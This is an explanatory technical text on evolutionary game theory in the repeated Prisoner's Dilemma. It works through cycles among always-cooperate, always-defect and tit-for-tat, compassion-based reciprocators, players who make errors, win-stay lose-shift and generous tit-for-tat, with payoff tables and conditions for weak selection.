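As long as there are defectors, TFT spreads if its share is above c/((m − 1)(b − c)). This is the invasion barrier for TFT against ALLD alone, and the share of ALLC doesn't change it. Wang, Fu and colleagues give this critical share in *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations*, along with a second one from the fixed-share rule, cm/(b(m − 1)). Cooperators gain on defectors when TFT's share is above this second value.

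In the example the two shares are 2.2 and 18.5 per cent. If 5 per cent of players use TFT, 45 per cent ALLC and 50 per cent ALLD, defectors earn 27.3 on average, TFT players 24.5 and ALLC players 20, against a population average of 23.9. Defectors and TFT players therefore both become more common at the expense of ALLC. Once TFT has passed 18.5 per cent, ALLC, like TFT, grows relative to ALLD, and the defectors die out.

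In a finite population, ALLC and TFT are then tied and their shares drift. A defector who appears while TFT is above 18.5 per cent is at a disadvantage. If TFT is between 2.2 and 18.5 per cent, defectors spread for a while, but TFT also spreads and eventually stops them, unless random fluctuations prevent this. If TFT has fallen below 2.2 per cent, defectors normally take over. TFT then has to get back above 2.2 per cent by chance before the sequence from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD can start again.

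Wang and colleagues also calculated how often a single TFT player takes over a mixture of ALLC and ALLD players. With 50 players, the TFT player was more likely than a neutral mutant to take over at least some mixtures if b/c exceeded (m + 2)/(m − 1), the threshold that the one-third law gives for TFT against ALLD alone. For this to hold in every mixture, b/c had to exceed about (m + 2.6)/(m − 1). With ten rounds, the two thresholds are 1.33 and 1.40. In a large population under weak selection, averaging the equation for z over neutral invasion attempts gives the first threshold for every mixture that contains defectors. The gap between the thresholds must therefore come from the small population or from the strength of selection (Nδ was about 5).

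### The cycle when tit-for-tat has a cost

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied this cycle in finite populations with mutation. Their game had ten rounds with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1. Keeping track of the opponent's last move also reduced a TFT player's payoff by a fixed amount per encounter, here written κ.

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
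|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| ALLD earns | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT earns | 30 − κ | 9.1 − κ | 30 − κ |

Always defect (ALLD) is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it. The usual theory for infinite populations therefore predicts defection. Imhof and colleagues instead observed oscillations from ALLD to tit-for-tat (TFT) to always cooperate (ALLC) and back, and found that the population could spend almost all its time at TFT.

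The payoffs suggest why the stages differ in length. In a population of TFT players, an ALLC player earns only κ more than the others, so ALLC spreads slowly if κ is small. In a population of ALLC players, a defector earns 20 more than the others and spreads fast. Among defectors, TFT players at first earn 0.9 + κ less than the defectors, but they earn more once their share exceeds (0.9 + κ)/16.9, which is 8 per cent for κ = 0.5.

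TFT does less well in this game under weak selection. With rare mutation, L is (15.1 − 4κ)/3 for TFT and (13.9 + 2κ)/3 for ALLD. TFT is therefore more abundant than ALLD only if κ is below 0.2, which is less than one per cent of the 30 points that two cooperators earn from each other. With frequent mutation, ALLD is more abundant even when κ is zero. The population therefore concentrates on TFT only when selection is strong enough to keep it away from equal abundances.

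The direction of the cycle, on the other hand, is already present under weak selection. In the donation game without a cost for TFT, add up the scores around the cycle: b(m − 1) − c(m + 1) for TFT replacing ALLD, zero for ALLC replacing TFT, and 2cm for ALLD replacing ALLC. The total is

(b + c)(m − 1),

which is positive whenever there is more than one round. With rare mutation, the population therefore makes each of these three changes more often than its reverse. The excess is proportional to Nδ. With m = 10, b = 6, c = 1 and Nδ = 0.01, each change is about a tenth more common than its reverse, so an observer would see mostly random switching with a slight tendency to go round one way.

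### Cycles that mutation sustains

Mutation can sustain a cycle even without chance. Imhof and colleagues found that, in an infinite population, some combinations of mutation rate and TFT's cost produce a stable limit cycle, a closed loop of strategy mixtures that attracts nearby mixtures. The population then repeats the same oscillation indefinitely. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked how much these cycles depend on which strategies mutate into which.

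The model has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and endless encounters, so payoffs are averages per round and the first round doesn't affect them. Without mutation or a cost for TFT, almost every starting mixture leads to full cooperation between TFT and ALLC players. With even a small cost, ALLC replaces TFT, ALLD then replaces ALLC, and cooperation dies out. Limit cycles are impossible without mutation, because a general theorem rules them out for replicator equations with three strategies.

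Toupo and colleagues then allowed only one strategy to mutate into one other. All six possible mutations produced stable limit cycles for some mutation rates and costs, and the population always moved from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. These cycles occurred even when mutation never created TFT players. For example, when ALLD mutated into ALLC with probability 0.08 and TFT cost 0.04 per round, defectors were nearly absent except during brief spikes. A few TFT players always remained to start the recovery, because a rare strategy doesn't disappear completely in an infinite population.

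Limit cycles exist only within a certain range of mutation rates and costs. At one edge of this range, the cycle shrinks to a single mixture of strategies that still contains a lot of cooperation, and the population spirals towards it. At the other edge, the cycle meets an unstable equilibrium and disappears. In the two cases that Toupo and colleagues describe in full, nearly all mixtures beyond that edge lead to ALLD or close to it. Within the range, a second stable state at or near ALLD can exist alongside the cycle, so the outcome may depend on where the population starts. With equal mutation between all strategies, the cycle is the only stable outcome for some parameters.

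For each of the handful of mutation patterns that Toupo and colleagues checked, the range extends down to arbitrarily small costs and mutation rates. They conjecture that this holds for any pattern but have no proof. Leaving out the first round also helps TFT. With a finite number of rounds, a TFT player loses something to each defector even without a cost, and a population of defectors is harder to invade.

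Cycles can persist in finite populations even where the infinite-population equations predict that they die away. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, analysed the game of Imhof and colleagues in the case where an infinite population would spiral into a stable mixture of strategies. Random births and deaths keep pushing a finite population away from this mixture, and after each push it begins to spiral back. This produces an irregular but persistent oscillation, which Bladon and colleagues call a quasi-cycle. They calculated which oscillation frequencies dominate and how the mutation rate affects them, and compared the size of the oscillations under four rules for updating the population, including the Moran process and imitation by pairwise comparison.

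A cost for conditional strategies also matters when players can choose from more than these three strategies. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) shows that with small complexity costs, ALLD has an invasion barrier against all other strategies. Every more cooperative equilibrium is vulnerable to indirect invasion, in which one mutant makes it possible for another to invade, as ALLC does for ALLD in a population of TFT players. Average cooperation can still be anywhere between zero and its level without such costs, because a population that keeps leaving cooperative states may also keep returning to them.

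How often cooperation returns depends on both mutation and selection. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), populations under weak selection mostly defected when mutation was rare and were in an intermediate state when it was frequent. Under stronger selection, cooperation dominated at intermediate mutation rates. With 1,000 players and selection 1,000 times as strong as the weakest tested, the population cooperated almost all the time once the mutation rate reached about one in 10,000, but cooperation collapsed when mutation became too frequent.

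## Four types, with friendly and suspicious reciprocators

Tit-for-tat (TFT) needs more than one round to reciprocate. *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) obtains reciprocators in a single round from people's concern for one another. Some of these reciprocators are suspicious, meaning that they start by defecting. When they are present, weak selection can favour unconditional cooperators even when mutation is rare, which never happens with ALLC, ALLD and TFT alone.

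The model appeared as a preprint in January 2024. Mintz (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Artificial Agents*, lists it as published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* the same year.

### How compassion sorts people into types

Each person gives a weight θ, between 0 and 1, to the other player's payoff and a weight 1 − θ to their own. Mintz and Fu call this weight compassion. People choose the action that makes

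(1 − θ) × own payoff + θ × other player's payoff

as large as possible. Cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting costs a player T − R and gains the other player R − S. Cooperating with a defector costs P − S and gains the other T − P. In both cases the cost and the gain add up to T − S, so a person cooperates with a cooperator if θ is above

θ_C = (T − R)/(T − S)

and with a defector if θ is above

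θ_D = (P − S)/(T − S).

With T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, these thresholds are 0.12 and 0.29. People whose compassion is below 0.12 defect against everyone, those above 0.29 cooperate with everyone, and those in between are reciprocators. Nobody gains by randomising, because the weighted payoff is linear in the probability of cooperating.

Reciprocators need something to respond to, so each person also has a default action, which the partner can see. A friendly reciprocator (R_C) cooperates by default and a suspicious one (R_D) defects. Nobody can see how compassionate a partner is, so cooperators can't single one another out. Reproduction depends only on payoffs, and compassion can only lower a person's own payoff in a given encounter.

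With C for unconditional cooperators and D for unconditional defectors, the payoffs are as follows.

| | against C | against R_C | against R_D | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C earns | R | R | R | S |
| R_C earns | R | R | T | P |
| R_D earns | R | S | P | P |
| D earns | T | P | P | P |

Two friendly reciprocators cooperate with each other, and two suspicious ones defect. When a friendly reciprocator meets a suspicious one, each responds to the other's default action, so the friendly one defects and earns T while the suspicious one cooperates and earns S.

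### When weak selection favours each type

Mintz and Fu put this table into the general condition of Antal and colleagues. For rare mutation, the scores of C against its three rivals are

C against R_C: R + R − R − R = 0

C against R_D: R + R − R − P = R − P

C against D: R + S − T − P.

They add up to S + 2R − T − 2P, so selection favours C if

S + 2R > T + 2P.

For frequent mutation, C earns (3R + S)/4 on average and the average of the whole table is (3R + S + T + 3P)/8. Selection then favours C if

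S + 3R > T + 3P.

Put another way, the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, must exceed half of T − S when mutation is rare and a third of it when mutation is frequent. The same two differences determine the result for every type.

| | 4L | 8H |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2(R − P) − (T − S) | 3(R − P) − (T − S) |
| R_C | 2(R − P) + (T − S) | (R − P) + (T − S) |
| R_D | −2(R − P) − (T − S) | −(R − P) − (T − S) |
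| D | (T − S) − 2(R − P) | (T − S) − 3(R − P) |

R_C is always the most abundant type. Selection favours it at every mutation rate and never favours R_D. Each entry for D is the negative of the entry for C, so selection favours D exactly when it opposes C.

In the example with T = 1.2 and S = −0.5, C meets both conditions but gains little. With rare mutation and Nδ = 0.1, the abundances are 0.262 for R_C, 0.251 for C, 0.249 for D and 0.238 for R_D, compared with 0.25 for each type without selection.

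Selection favours cooperative behaviour in more games than it favours C. With rare mutation, the amount of cooperation is the combined share of C and R_C. The values of L for these two types sum to R − P, which is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Selection therefore raises the amount of cooperation above one half in every game to which the table applies, including games in which it opposes C. By contrast, with ALLC, ALLD and TFT in a long donation game, selection promotes cooperation under rare mutation only if b/c exceeds 3.

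### What cooperators gain from suspicious reciprocators

Mintz and Fu attribute the success of cooperators to the buffer effect. In a population where everyone defects, reciprocators behave like defectors, and differences in compassion below θ_D don't affect payoffs. When a more compassionate person appears and cooperates with everyone, the reciprocators already present act as the buffer.

This explanation fits frequent mutation, when about half of the population are reciprocators of one kind or the other. When mutation is rare, cooperators usually face defectors without a buffer. C then gains only from its positive score against R_D, since it ties with R_C and loses to D. Without R_D in the model, the condition for rare mutation becomes R + S > T + P, which fails in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing R_C instead leaves the condition S + 2R > T + 2P unchanged. Mintz and Fu don't separate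 the contributions this way, but the separation follows directly from the general condition.

Suspicious reciprocators lose to cooperators because they defect against one another, although each of them would cooperate with a cooperator. If a share x of the population plays C and the rest are suspicious reciprocators, a C player earns R from everybody, while a suspicious reciprocator earns R from cooperators and P from its own kind. The lead of C is

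(1 − x)(R − P),

which is positive at every x below 1. C can gain enough by displacing suspicious reciprocators to make up for its losses to defectors.

This result requires suspicious reciprocators to stay suspicious. In the table, they defect against one another however many cooperators they have met. In Mintz and Fu's model of large populations, a reciprocator's latest action becomes its new default. A cooperator among suspicious reciprocators then turns some of them into friendly ones, who earn R from each other, so C's lead shrinks. If one cooperator converted them all at once, C would tie with both kinds of reciprocator, and under rare mutation only its loss to D would remain.

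### Which games have reciprocators

Reciprocators exist only if θ_C is below θ_D, which means that

S + T < R + P.

The standard example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, fails this test. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers it by only 1 and raises the other player's by 4. A moderately compassionate person, with θ between 0.2 and 0.4, therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

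Mintz and Fu exclude such games because these middle types help defectors and harm cooperators. The general condition supports excluding them. If the two middle types always do the opposite of their partner's default action, C scores negatively against every other type and has the lowest row average, so weak selection opposes C at every mutation rate and favours D.

Selection can therefore favour C in the compassion model only if the game meets two requirements. With P = 0 and R = 1, the remaining payoffs are T > 1 and S < 0. Reciprocators exist if S < 1 − T, and selection favours C if S > T − 2 when mutation is rare or S > T − 3 when it is frequent. The following table gives the values of S that meet both requirements.

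| T | Rare mutation | Frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.9 to −0.1 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| 1.25 | −0.75 to −0.25 | −1.75 to −0.25 |
| 1.5 | none | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| 1.75 | none | −1.25 to −0.75 |
| 2 | none | none |

With T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis, the region for rare mutation is a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, −1) and (1.5, −0.5). For frequent mutation, the corners are (1, 0), (1, −2) and (2, −1), and the area is four times as large. The region for rare mutation is half of the triangle of games with S > T − 2. The other half consists of games without reciprocators, but Mintz and Fu describe the region as the whole triangle.

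The payoff S must be neither too high nor too low. If S is close to P, people lose little by cooperating with a defector, so those who cooperate with cooperators also cooperate with defectors. If S is very low, cooperators lose too much when they compete with defectors.

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *The Evolution of Pro-Social Norms*, use another scale, with S = 0 and T = 1, so R and P lie between 0 and 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma. If one picks R and P at random on this scale, half of the games have reciprocators. Weak selection favours C in a quarter of those games when mutation is rare and in four ninths of them when it is frequent.

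### The same types in a repeated game

The donation game lies on the boundary because S + T and R + P both equal b − c. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, whatever the other does, so θ_C and θ_D both equal c/(b + c). Players above this value always cooperate and players below it always defect, so nobody reciprocates.

The table still describes a long donation game in which the reciprocators are TFT and suspicious TFT, which differs from TFT only in defecting in the first round. One pair of entries differs. When TFT meets suspicious TFT, they take turns cooperating, so each earns (b − c)/2 per round instead of b for one and −c for the other. These two payoffs still add up to b − c, and only their sum affects the conditions for ALLC and ALLD. Per round, L for ALLC is (b − 3c)/4 and H is (b − 2c)/4, so selection favours ALLC if

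b/c > (3 + 2μ)/(1 + μ).

The following table compares this threshold with the one for ALLC, ALLD and TFT alone, also in a long game.

| μ | With suspicious TFT | Without suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 3 | no benefit is enough |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 4.6 |
| very large | 2 | 4 |

For m rounds, the threshold is (3m + 1)/(m − 1) when mutation is rare and 2m/(m − 1) when it is frequent. With ten rounds, these are 3.44 and 2.22. The fixed-share rule with z = 1/2 gives the same threshold for frequent mutation, because TFT and suspicious TFT together make up half of the population.

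Removing one kind of reciprocator at a time shows how much each contributes to the success of ALLC in a long game.

| Strategies present | Rare mutation: b/c above | Frequent mutation: b/c above |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, suspicious TFT | 3 | 2 |
| ALLC, ALLD, suspicious TFT | 3 | 2.5 |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT | never | 4 |
| ALLC, ALLD | never | never |

When mutation is frequent, TFT alone and suspicious TFT alone provide the same buffer, so ALLC overtakes ALLD at b/c = 3 in both cases. The thresholds in the table differ because TFT raises the population average that ALLC has to beat, while suspicious TFT lowers that average once b/c is above 2, where it earns less than ALLC.

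The alternation between TFT and suspicious TFT also changes which strategy is the most abundant. Selection still favours TFT and opposes suspicious TFT at every mutation rate. But ALLC now earns b − c per round from suspicious TFT, while TFT earns half as much from it. If b/c is above 3, ALLC overtakes TFT at

μ > 2(b + c)/(b − 3c).

With b = 6 and c = 1, this value of μ is about 4.7. Without suspicious TFT, ALLC is never more abundant than TFT.

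### When mutation favours some types

Mintz and Fu point out that uniform mutation doesn't suit their model well. If mutation changes a person's compassion, a defector is more likely to become a reciprocator than to become an unconditional cooperator, because becoming a reciprocator takes a smaller change.

Suppose first that a mutant becomes type j with probability p_j, whatever its parent was. By the rule for unequal mutation, selection raises C above its neutral share under rare mutation if

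p_RD(R − P) > p_D(T + P − R − S).

The probabilities for C and R_C drop out, because C has no score against its own kind and ties with R_C. For a long donation game, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + 2p_D/p_RD.

This means b/c has to exceed 3 if mutation produces suspicious reciprocators and defectors equally often, and 11 if it produces five defectors for every suspicious reciprocator.

In the compassion model, the mutation probabilities depend on the game. Suppose a mutant's compassion is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and half of all reciprocators are friendly. In the game with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, 71 per cent of mutants are cooperators, 12 per cent are defectors and 9 per cent are suspicious reciprocators. Selection raises the share of cooperators slightly above 71 per cent. If T rises to 1.25, 14 per cent of mutants are defectors and only 7 per cent are suspicious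 reciprocators, and selection lowers the share of cooperators. With uniform mutation, selection favours cooperators in both games.

These probabilities still don't depend on the parent, which was the point of Mintz and Fu's objection. For rare mutation one can take that dependence into account by balancing the takeovers into and out of each uniform population. Let mutations between C and D be g times as common as mutations between either of them and either kind of reciprocator, with both directions equally common. Selection then favours C if

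R − P > g(T + P − R − S).

Uniform mutation is the case g = 1. If small changes in compassion are more common than large ones, g is below 1 and the condition is easier to meet, so assuming uniform mutation underestimates how well cooperators do. For a long donation game, the condition is b/c > 1 + 2g. It always holds at g = 0, because cooperators and defectors then never compete directly. Cooperators beat suspicious reciprocators and tie with friendly ones, while defectors lose to friendly reciprocators and tie with suspicious ones.

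### How many reciprocators a large population needs

Mintz and Fu also studied an infinite population in which each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff, so selection isn't weak. Reciprocators in this version change their default action, becoming friendly after meeting a cooperator and suspicious after meeting a defector. When a friendly reciprocator meets a suspicious one, they exchange defaults.

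Consider a single cooperator in a population with a share r of suspicious reciprocators and a share 1 − r of defectors. The cooperator earns rR + (1 − r)S on average and everyone else earns P, so the cooperator does better at first if

r > (P − S)/(R − S).

In the donation game this is the familiar c/b. Mintz and Fu found that such an initial lead doesn't guarantee success, because more cooperators can make the population vulnerable to the remaining defectors. Defectors earn T from each new cooperator while reciprocators earn only R, so at first the spread of cooperators helps defectors more than it helps the reciprocators who hold them back.

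Mintz and Fu therefore followed the population over time to find what share of reciprocators would let cooperators invade. A higher R reduced the required share, while P had less effect. Cooperators could invade when R was above 2P, but no share was enough when R was below it. With S = 0, the initial requirement r > P/R becomes r > 1/2 when R = 2P.

Reciprocators can also protect a cooperative population from defectors. In one run, a few defectors entered a population of cooperators with a small number of reciprocators. The defectors spread at first, but reciprocators lose less to defectors than cooperators do, so the reciprocators' share rose too. After about 60 steps there were enough reciprocators to give defectors a lower payoff than cooperators. The defectors then died out and the cooperators recovered. With slightly fewer reciprocators at the start, the defectors would have taken over.

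In simulations with rare changes in compassion, a finite population switched back and forth between states in which nearly everyone cooperated and states in which nearly everyone defected.

### Norms other than compassion

Mintz and Fu compare four norms, including compassion. Under each norm, a person weighs their own payoff against another quantity. For universalizability, which they take from Immanuel Kant, that quantity is the payoff everyone would get if everyone acted the same way, which is R for cooperating and P for defecting. A person cooperates with a cooperator if the weight on the norm is above (T − R)/(T − P), and with a defector if it is above (P − S)/(R − S).

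When S + T < R + P, this norm produces the same types as compassion. Mintz and Fu say that reciprocators occupy a wider range of weights than under compassion and therefore provide a stronger buffer. The formulas in the preprint imply the opposite. Both thresholds are higher than under compassion, and the width of the range is the width under compassion multiplied by

(R − P)(T − S)/((R − S)(T − P)),

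which is below 1 in every Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game that Mintz and Fu use to illustrate the norms, with T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.6 and S = 0, reciprocators have weights from 0.30 to 0.60 under compassion and from 0.75 to 0.86 under universalizability.

Universalizability and compassion give the same payoff table, so under weak selection with uniform mutation, the conditions that favour cooperators are identical for both norms. A wider range of reciprocators therefore can't explain why, in simulations, cooperation invaded defecting populations in more games under universalizability than under compassion.

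If S + T > R + P, people who follow the universalizability norm may do best by cooperating only some of the time. With T = 1, R = 0.2, P = 0.1 and S = 0, everyone earns 0.2 if all cooperate, but 0.33 on average if each person cooperates with probability 0.57. The average is higher because a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. Cooperation never emerged in Mintz and Fu's simulations of such games, although it survived in some of them once it was common.

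The reciprocity norm rewards people for acting as their partner does. As its weight increases, a person's best probability of cooperating rises from zero towards the partner's probability but never exceeds it. A population of defectors therefore has nobody who would cooperate first. In the simulations, cooperation never invaded a population of defectors, and defectors always took over cooperative populations.

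The equity norm rewards equal payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between two players' payoffs is (T − S) times the difference between their probabilities of cooperating. Equity is therefore the reciprocity norm with a different strictness, and it didn't produce cooperation either.

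## Players who make mistakes or remember their own last move

In the cases so far, players always make the move they intend. In a long game, even rare mistakes change what TFT earns. If two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the partner copies that defection in the next round, while the first player copies the partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as back to cooperation.

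When two TFT players sometimes make mistakes, each of the four combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time in the long run. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, therefore give their average payoff per round as (R + S + T + P)/4. In the donation game this is (b − c)/2, half of what they would earn without mistakes.

Making mistakes rarer helps in a short game but not in an endless one, where it lengthens the periods of retaliation as much as the periods of cooperation. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two TFT players get through ten rounds without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, so the earlier results for ten rounds remain roughly right.

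### Four rules that react to the partner's last move

Baek and colleagues applied the weak-selection condition for rare mutation to infinitely repeated donation games in which each intended move fails with a small probability ε. They set b = 1, so c is also the cost-to-benefit ratio. Their smallest set contains the four deterministic rules that depend only on the partner's last move: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-TFT, which defects after the partner cooperates and cooperates after the partner defects. When errors are very rare, the payoffs per round are as follows.

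| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT | against anti-TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | 1 − c | −c | 1 − c | −c |
| ALLD earns | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TFT earns | 1 − c | 0 | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − c)/2 |
| anti-TFT earns | 1 | −c | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − c)/2 |

Baek and colleagues found that L is −c(1 − 2ε) for ALLC, c(1 − 2ε) for ALLD and zero for the other two. ALLD therefore leads at every cost. The scores of ALLC against its three rivals confirm its value:

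ALLC against ALLD: (1 − c) − c − 1 − 0 = −2c

ALLC against TFT: (1 − c) + (1 − c) − (1 − c) − (1 − c)/2 = (1 − c)/2

ALLC against anti-TFT: (1 − c) − c − 1 − (1 − c)/2 = −2c − (1 − c)/2.

They add up to −4c, and dividing by four gives −c. The factor 1 − 2ε is the difference between an ALLC player's probability of cooperating, 1 − ε, and a defector's, ε, so errors bring their behaviour slightly closer together.

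ALLC now has a positive score against TFT, with which it tied when nobody made mistakes. ALLC players don't retaliate after a mistake, so they earn twice as much among themselves as TFT players do. But against anti-TFT, ALLC loses exactly as much as it gains against TFT, plus another 2c. Its L is the same as if ALLC and ALLD were the only strategies.

Selection doesn't favour ALLC when mutation is frequent either. ALLC players receive help from ALLC and TFT players, and ALLD players from ALLC and anti-TFT players. When a quarter of the population uses each rule, both get help from half of their partners, but only ALLC players lose c in every round. The average payoffs are 1/2 − c for ALLC, 1/2 for ALLD and (1 − c)/2 for each of the other rules. The population average is also (1 − c)/2, so H is −c/2 for ALLC, c/2 for ALLD and zero for the rest. Each H is half the corresponding L, so the mutation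 rate drops out, as it does with two strategies.

Anti-TFT cancels the buffer effect because it helps defectors as much as TFT helps cooperators. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors only if the share of TFT exceeds the share of anti-TFT by more than c. Without anti-TFT, L for ALLC would be (1 − 5c)/6 and H would be (1 − 3c)/6. The table below compares the conditions for selection to favour ALLC in a very long game.

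| Strategies present | Rare mutation | Frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, no errors | never | b/c > 4 |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, rare errors | b/c > 5 | b/c > 3 |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, anti-TFT, rare errors | never | never |

Rare errors help ALLC at the expense of TFT in the three-strategy game. Without errors, TFT leads once b/c exceeds 2, but with errors its L and H are both zero, whatever the benefit.

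### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player that also remembers its own last move can recover from a mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of mixed populations with many probabilistic strategies.

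Suppose two WSLS players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. That player earns T and defects again, while the other earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. The mistake therefore interrupts their cooperation for two rounds, one in which a single player defects and one in which both do.

Against ALLC, a WSLS player who defects by mistake earns T, so it keeps defecting until another mistake by either player makes it cooperate again. Over a long game it defects in half of the rounds. This is exploitation more than punishment, since the ALLC player has done nothing to provoke it. It prevents ALLC from spreading in a WSLS population, although ALLC can spread among TFT players. WSLS does poorly against ALLD because it earns P or S in every round, so it keeps changing its move and cooperates with the defector every second round.

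There are sixteen deterministic rules that use both players' last moves, including the four reactive ones. For this set, Baek and colleagues found that, apart from small corrections for errors,

L = (151 − 89c)/240 for WSLS and L = c for ALLD.

Both are positive for every c, so selection favours both rules. WSLS is the most abundant of the sixteen if c is below 151/329 (about 0.46), or equivalently if b/c exceeds 2.18. At c = 0.2, for example, L is 0.56 for WSLS and 0.20 for ALLD.

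The odd-looking fractions have a simple origin. In a donation game, a player's payoff is the cooperation it receives minus c times the cooperation it gives. Substituting this into the definition of L gives two terms:

(1 − c) × (cooperation with its own kind − the average of this over all rules)

(1 + c) × (cooperation received − cooperation given),

where the second term averages over all rules as opponents. WSLS players cooperate with one another almost always, while the average rule cooperates with its own kind half of the time. The first term is therefore (1 − c)/2. Going through all sixteen pairings shows that a WSLS player cooperates in half of the rounds on average and receives cooperation in 62.9 per cent of them. The difference is 31/240, so

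L = (1 − c)/2 + 31(1 + c)/240,

which equals the value that Baek and colleagues give. Almost the whole surplus in cooperation comes from two peculiar rules that end up cooperating in every round while WSLS defects. What WSLS gains from ALLC, by contrast, it loses to ALLD.

Baek and colleagues considered only rare mutation. The same pairings give the result for frequent mutation, and it is less favourable to WSLS. Cooperation with its own kind then matters little, because only one partner in sixteen uses the same rule. The average payoff of WSLS is 1/2 + 31/240 − c/2, compared with 1/2 for ALLD, so WSLS is ahead only if c is below 31/120, or about 0.26. For any mutation rate μ, the requirement is

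c < (151 + 31μ)/(329 + 120μ),

which gives 0.41 at μ = 1 and 0.30 at μ = 10. Frequent mutation helped ALLC in the earlier cases by keeping reciprocators present. It hinders WSLS, which does best when it has the population to itself.

### Tit-for-tat as a stepping stone

Most of the sixteen rules contribute little to the threshold for rare mutation. With only ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS present, WSLS scores (1 + c)/2 against ALLC, (1 − 3c)/2 against ALLD and (1 − c)/2 against TFT. ALLD scores 2c against ALLC but loses to TFT for any value of c. Adding up the scores shows that WSLS is more abundant than ALLD if b/c exceeds 2.2, which is almost the same threshold as with all sixteen rules. Without TFT, b/c has to exceed 3.

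Imhof and colleagues studied ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS in large populations with rare mutation and errors. They held the intensity of selection fixed while N grew, so Nδ became large even if payoffs had only a small effect on each birth. The population then spends almost all its time in one uniform state. Without TFT, that state is WSLS if b/c is above 3 and selection is weak enough, or if b/c is above about 3.6 under strong selection. Otherwise it is ALLD. Adding TFT lowers the threshold to 2 at any intensity of selection.

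| Strategies present | Rare mutation, Nδ small | Frequent mutation, Nδ small | Rare mutation, large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC, ALLD, WSLS | 3 | 4 | 3 if selection is weak |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| all sixteen rules | 2.18 | 3.87 | |

WSLS is more abundant than ALLD when b/c is above 3 without TFT, or above 2 with TFT. Imhof and colleagues attribute this difference to how the population moves away from defection. Without TFT, WSLS has to take over from ALLD directly, which is easier than the reverse only if b/c is above 3. With TFT present, TFT can displace ALLD first, so WSLS only has to withstand ALLD once WSLS is common. This requires b > 2c, because a defector among WSLS players earns b/2 per round while they earn b − c. Imhof and colleagues call TFT a catalyst for cooperation because it makes the change possible but never becomes the dominant strategy.

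With only ALLC, ALLD and TFT, the population ends up in the ALLD state however large the benefit is. ALLC players don't retaliate after mistakes, so they spread easily among TFT players, and defectors then spread easily among ALLC players. The chance that a single TFT or ALLC player takes over from ALLD falls exponentially as the population grows. When Nδ is small, these takeovers are easier to reverse, and ALLC is the most common strategy if b/c is above 5.

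### Rules that leave something to chance

TFT can also recover from mistakes if it sometimes forgives. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and cooperates with some probability after the partner has defected. Let α and β be a player's actual probabilities of cooperating in these two situations, including errors. A formula from Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, then gives the share of rounds in which such a player cooperates with its own kind as

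β/(1 − α + β).

For TFT this is 0.5 at any error rate. If players forgive one defection in ten and make a mistake in one move in a hundred, it is 0.92.

Probabilistic rules form a continuum, so one can't add up scores against a finite list of rivals. Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, divided a continuous range of strategies into ever finer steps and showed that the sums in L and H become integrals. A strategy is then favoured if its density exceeds the average density. Baek and colleagues used the integral for L to find the rule that weak selection favours most, assuming that a mutant's probabilities of cooperating are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With an error rate of one per cent, they found three ranges of cost for rules that react only to the partner's last move.

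| Cost-to-benefit ratio | Rule that selection favours most |
|---|---|
| below about 1/4 | generous tit-for-tat |
| about 1/4 to 2/5 | defect after cooperation, sometimes cooperate after defection |
| above about 2/5 | ALLD |

The two terms of L show why a little forgiveness raises it so much. TFT cooperates with its own kind half of the time and gives as much cooperation as it receives, so its L is about zero. If errors are much rarer than acts of forgiveness, GTFT players almost always cooperate with one another. They help defectors only in proportion to how often they forgive, so their L can come close to (1 − c)/2. This exceeds ALLD's L, which is c, when c is below 1/3. With errors in one move in a hundred, GTFT players must forgive more often to sustain cooperation, so they also help defectors more. This lowers the threshold for c to about 1/4.

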